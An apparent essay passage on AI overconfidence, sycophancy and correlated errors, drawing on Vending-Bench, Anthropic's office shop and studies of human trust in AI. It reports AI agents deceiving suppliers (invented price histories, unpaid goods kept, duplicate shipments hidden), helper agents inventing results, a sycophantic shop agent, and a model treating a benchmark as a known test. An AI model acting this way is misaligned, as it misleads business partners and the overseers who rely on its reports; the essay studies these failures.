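These figures, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), are a clear improvement on February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 did well by reaching about $8,000. But Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times as much as the best model. Ordinary shopkeepers might earn much less than that.

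Some models lost money by trusting suppliers too much. GPT-5.1 paid one supplier before agreeing on an order, and that supplier turned out to have gone out of business. The model also bought cans of soda for $2.40 each, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

A newer model made the opposite mistake. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th. The model recognised the test and remembered details from a paper about it. It suspected that failing suppliers were traps and that customers' complaints were test questions. Some of these suspicions were right, since the simulation does include dishonest suppliers. But the model placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices. Knowing more about a test can therefore make a model do worse on it, if the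 model misjudges how much suspicion is worthwhile.

### Rewards for sounding sure

People who sound certain often get hired and promoted, and training rewards models in a similar way. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train the model to produce more of the preferred kind. In 2024 Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues examined this kind of data and found that people were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" add to the reward for sounding sure.

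But the research agents didn't oversell their results. They started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. One reviewer complained that the writing was so "heavily hedged" that he could hardly tell what the agent had found. A model may overestimate its chance of success and still write cautiously when it knows a critical reviewer will read the result.

In the shop, Claudius's tendency to go along with people did more harm than false certainty. One employee told Claudius, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for a certain name for the shop's new AI manager, and Claudius accepted this. Soon afterwards it announced that another employee had been elected chief executive. Anthropic suspects that many such problems came from training the model to be helpful. An assistant that agrees with bad plans can make its users overconfident even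 if it isn't overconfident itself.

### Correction by another copy

In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a boss, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, to set targets and stop it giving away money. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Cash refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers, but it approved about eight times as many and also supported the onion contract.

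Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of its chief executive, Cash. Claudius and Cash ran on the same model, so they shared many weaknesses. People on a board may keep quiet because they fear the chief executive, but Cash approved most requests even though it had no reason to fear Claudius.

Copies of a model can correct one another when there is something definite to check. In the research experiment, the main agent handed some work to helper agents and checked their reports. The researchers found five cases in which a helper had invented or misreported results. The main agent had caught all five, although the only information it had was that it needed to double-check the helpers' work.

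Enron's directors had plenty of warnings and did little about them, and the AI agents had plenty of warnings too. AI reviewers found many of the same flaws as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds. But that reviewer mostly rated the papers as weak rejects, while the experts rejected them outright, and it listed the fatal flaws among many small ones. The agents then gave too much weight to a more lenient outside reviewing tool.

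It isn't clear that the AI reviewer could recognise good research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

### Without pride or a career

People sometimes continue a failing project because giving it up would embarrass them. An AI agent has no reputation or salary to protect, and the research agents did drop their most flattering claims, but they still stuck with weak approaches. Pride therefore can't be necessary for that mistake, though it may worsen it in people.

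AI agents can also behave dishonestly without a salary. An instruction to make as much money as possible seems to have been enough in Vending-Bench, where Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories to use against suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The final balance can make a dishonest model look like a good manager because it measures only money. In a real business, these tricks could lead to lawsuits and lost suppliers.

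The strongest reason to expect AI to avoid human patterns of failure is that developers can retrain it. A company can't give its chief executive a better memory, but the shop in Anthropic's office improved within months as newer models took over. Retraining doesn't guarantee progress in every skill, though. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less in the simulation than the older Opus 5, but the difference may be chance, because Opus 5's average had a margin of about $2,100 either way.

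### Many copies, one error

Retraining can correct every copy of a model at once, but the copies also share any errors that remain. Ten thousand copies doing accounting work may therefore all miss the same thing, whereas human accountants will make different mistakes and some will notice what others missed.

If three human reviewers each miss 20% of serious flaws, and their mistakes are unrelated, less than 1% of those flaws will get past all three (0.2³ = 0.8%). Now suppose the reviewers are copies of a model that also misses 20%, but three-quarters of those misses, or 15% of all serious flaws, are of a kind no copy ever detects. Three copies together will still miss about 15%, and using three hundred would barely lower that figure.

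Using models from different companies helps less than you might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Part of the excess may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which would also fool people answering independently.

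Kim and colleagues also found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported a similar trend the same year, and found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. As models improve, they will make fewer mistakes, but an organisation may gain less by asking one model to check another, because the second may be less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

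### How misplaced trust enters an organisation

Human checks work only if people can tell when a model is wrong. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people models' answers to factual questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated how accurate the answers were, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own internal probabilities did. Longer explanations made people more confident, though the answers that came with them were no more accurate.

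When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people's trust became more accurate. So part of the problem is that a model's wording may leave out useful information about its uncertainty. Rewording can't help with errors that the model's internal confidence doesn't reflect, such as the failed software fixes that reviewing models rated highly.

Skilled professionals can also misplace their trust in AI. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work with or without GPT-4. On a business problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4's ability, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. Today's models could probably solve that problem, but they have other limits, and users still have to guess where those are.

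People may also misjudge how well they have done with a model's help. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 people 20 reasoning problems from a law school admission test and let them use AI. They scored about three points higher than people normally do, but overestimated their scores by about four points. People often overestimate their scores on hard tests even without AI, so AI may not have caused the whole error.

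In an organisation, these mistakes can build on one another. For example, an analyst might ask a model for a market forecast and get a fluent page with no sign of doubt. She puts the forecast in a report, and her manager assumes someone who knows the market wrote it. If she asked for ten versions and used the most impressive one, the forecast will probably also be too optimistic, for the same reason that the best-looking of ten projects tends to disappoint.

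Agreement between departments can then make the error look like a well-supported conclusion. Suppose a chief executive thinks a plan has a 50% chance of working and asks three departments, each of which is right 70% of the time. All three approve. If they judged independently, the chance that the plan will work is

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.93

But if all three passed on the same model's answer, she has heard only one opinion, and the chance is only 70%. Unless somebody tells her where the answers came from, she will be far too confident even if she reasons correctly from what she was told.
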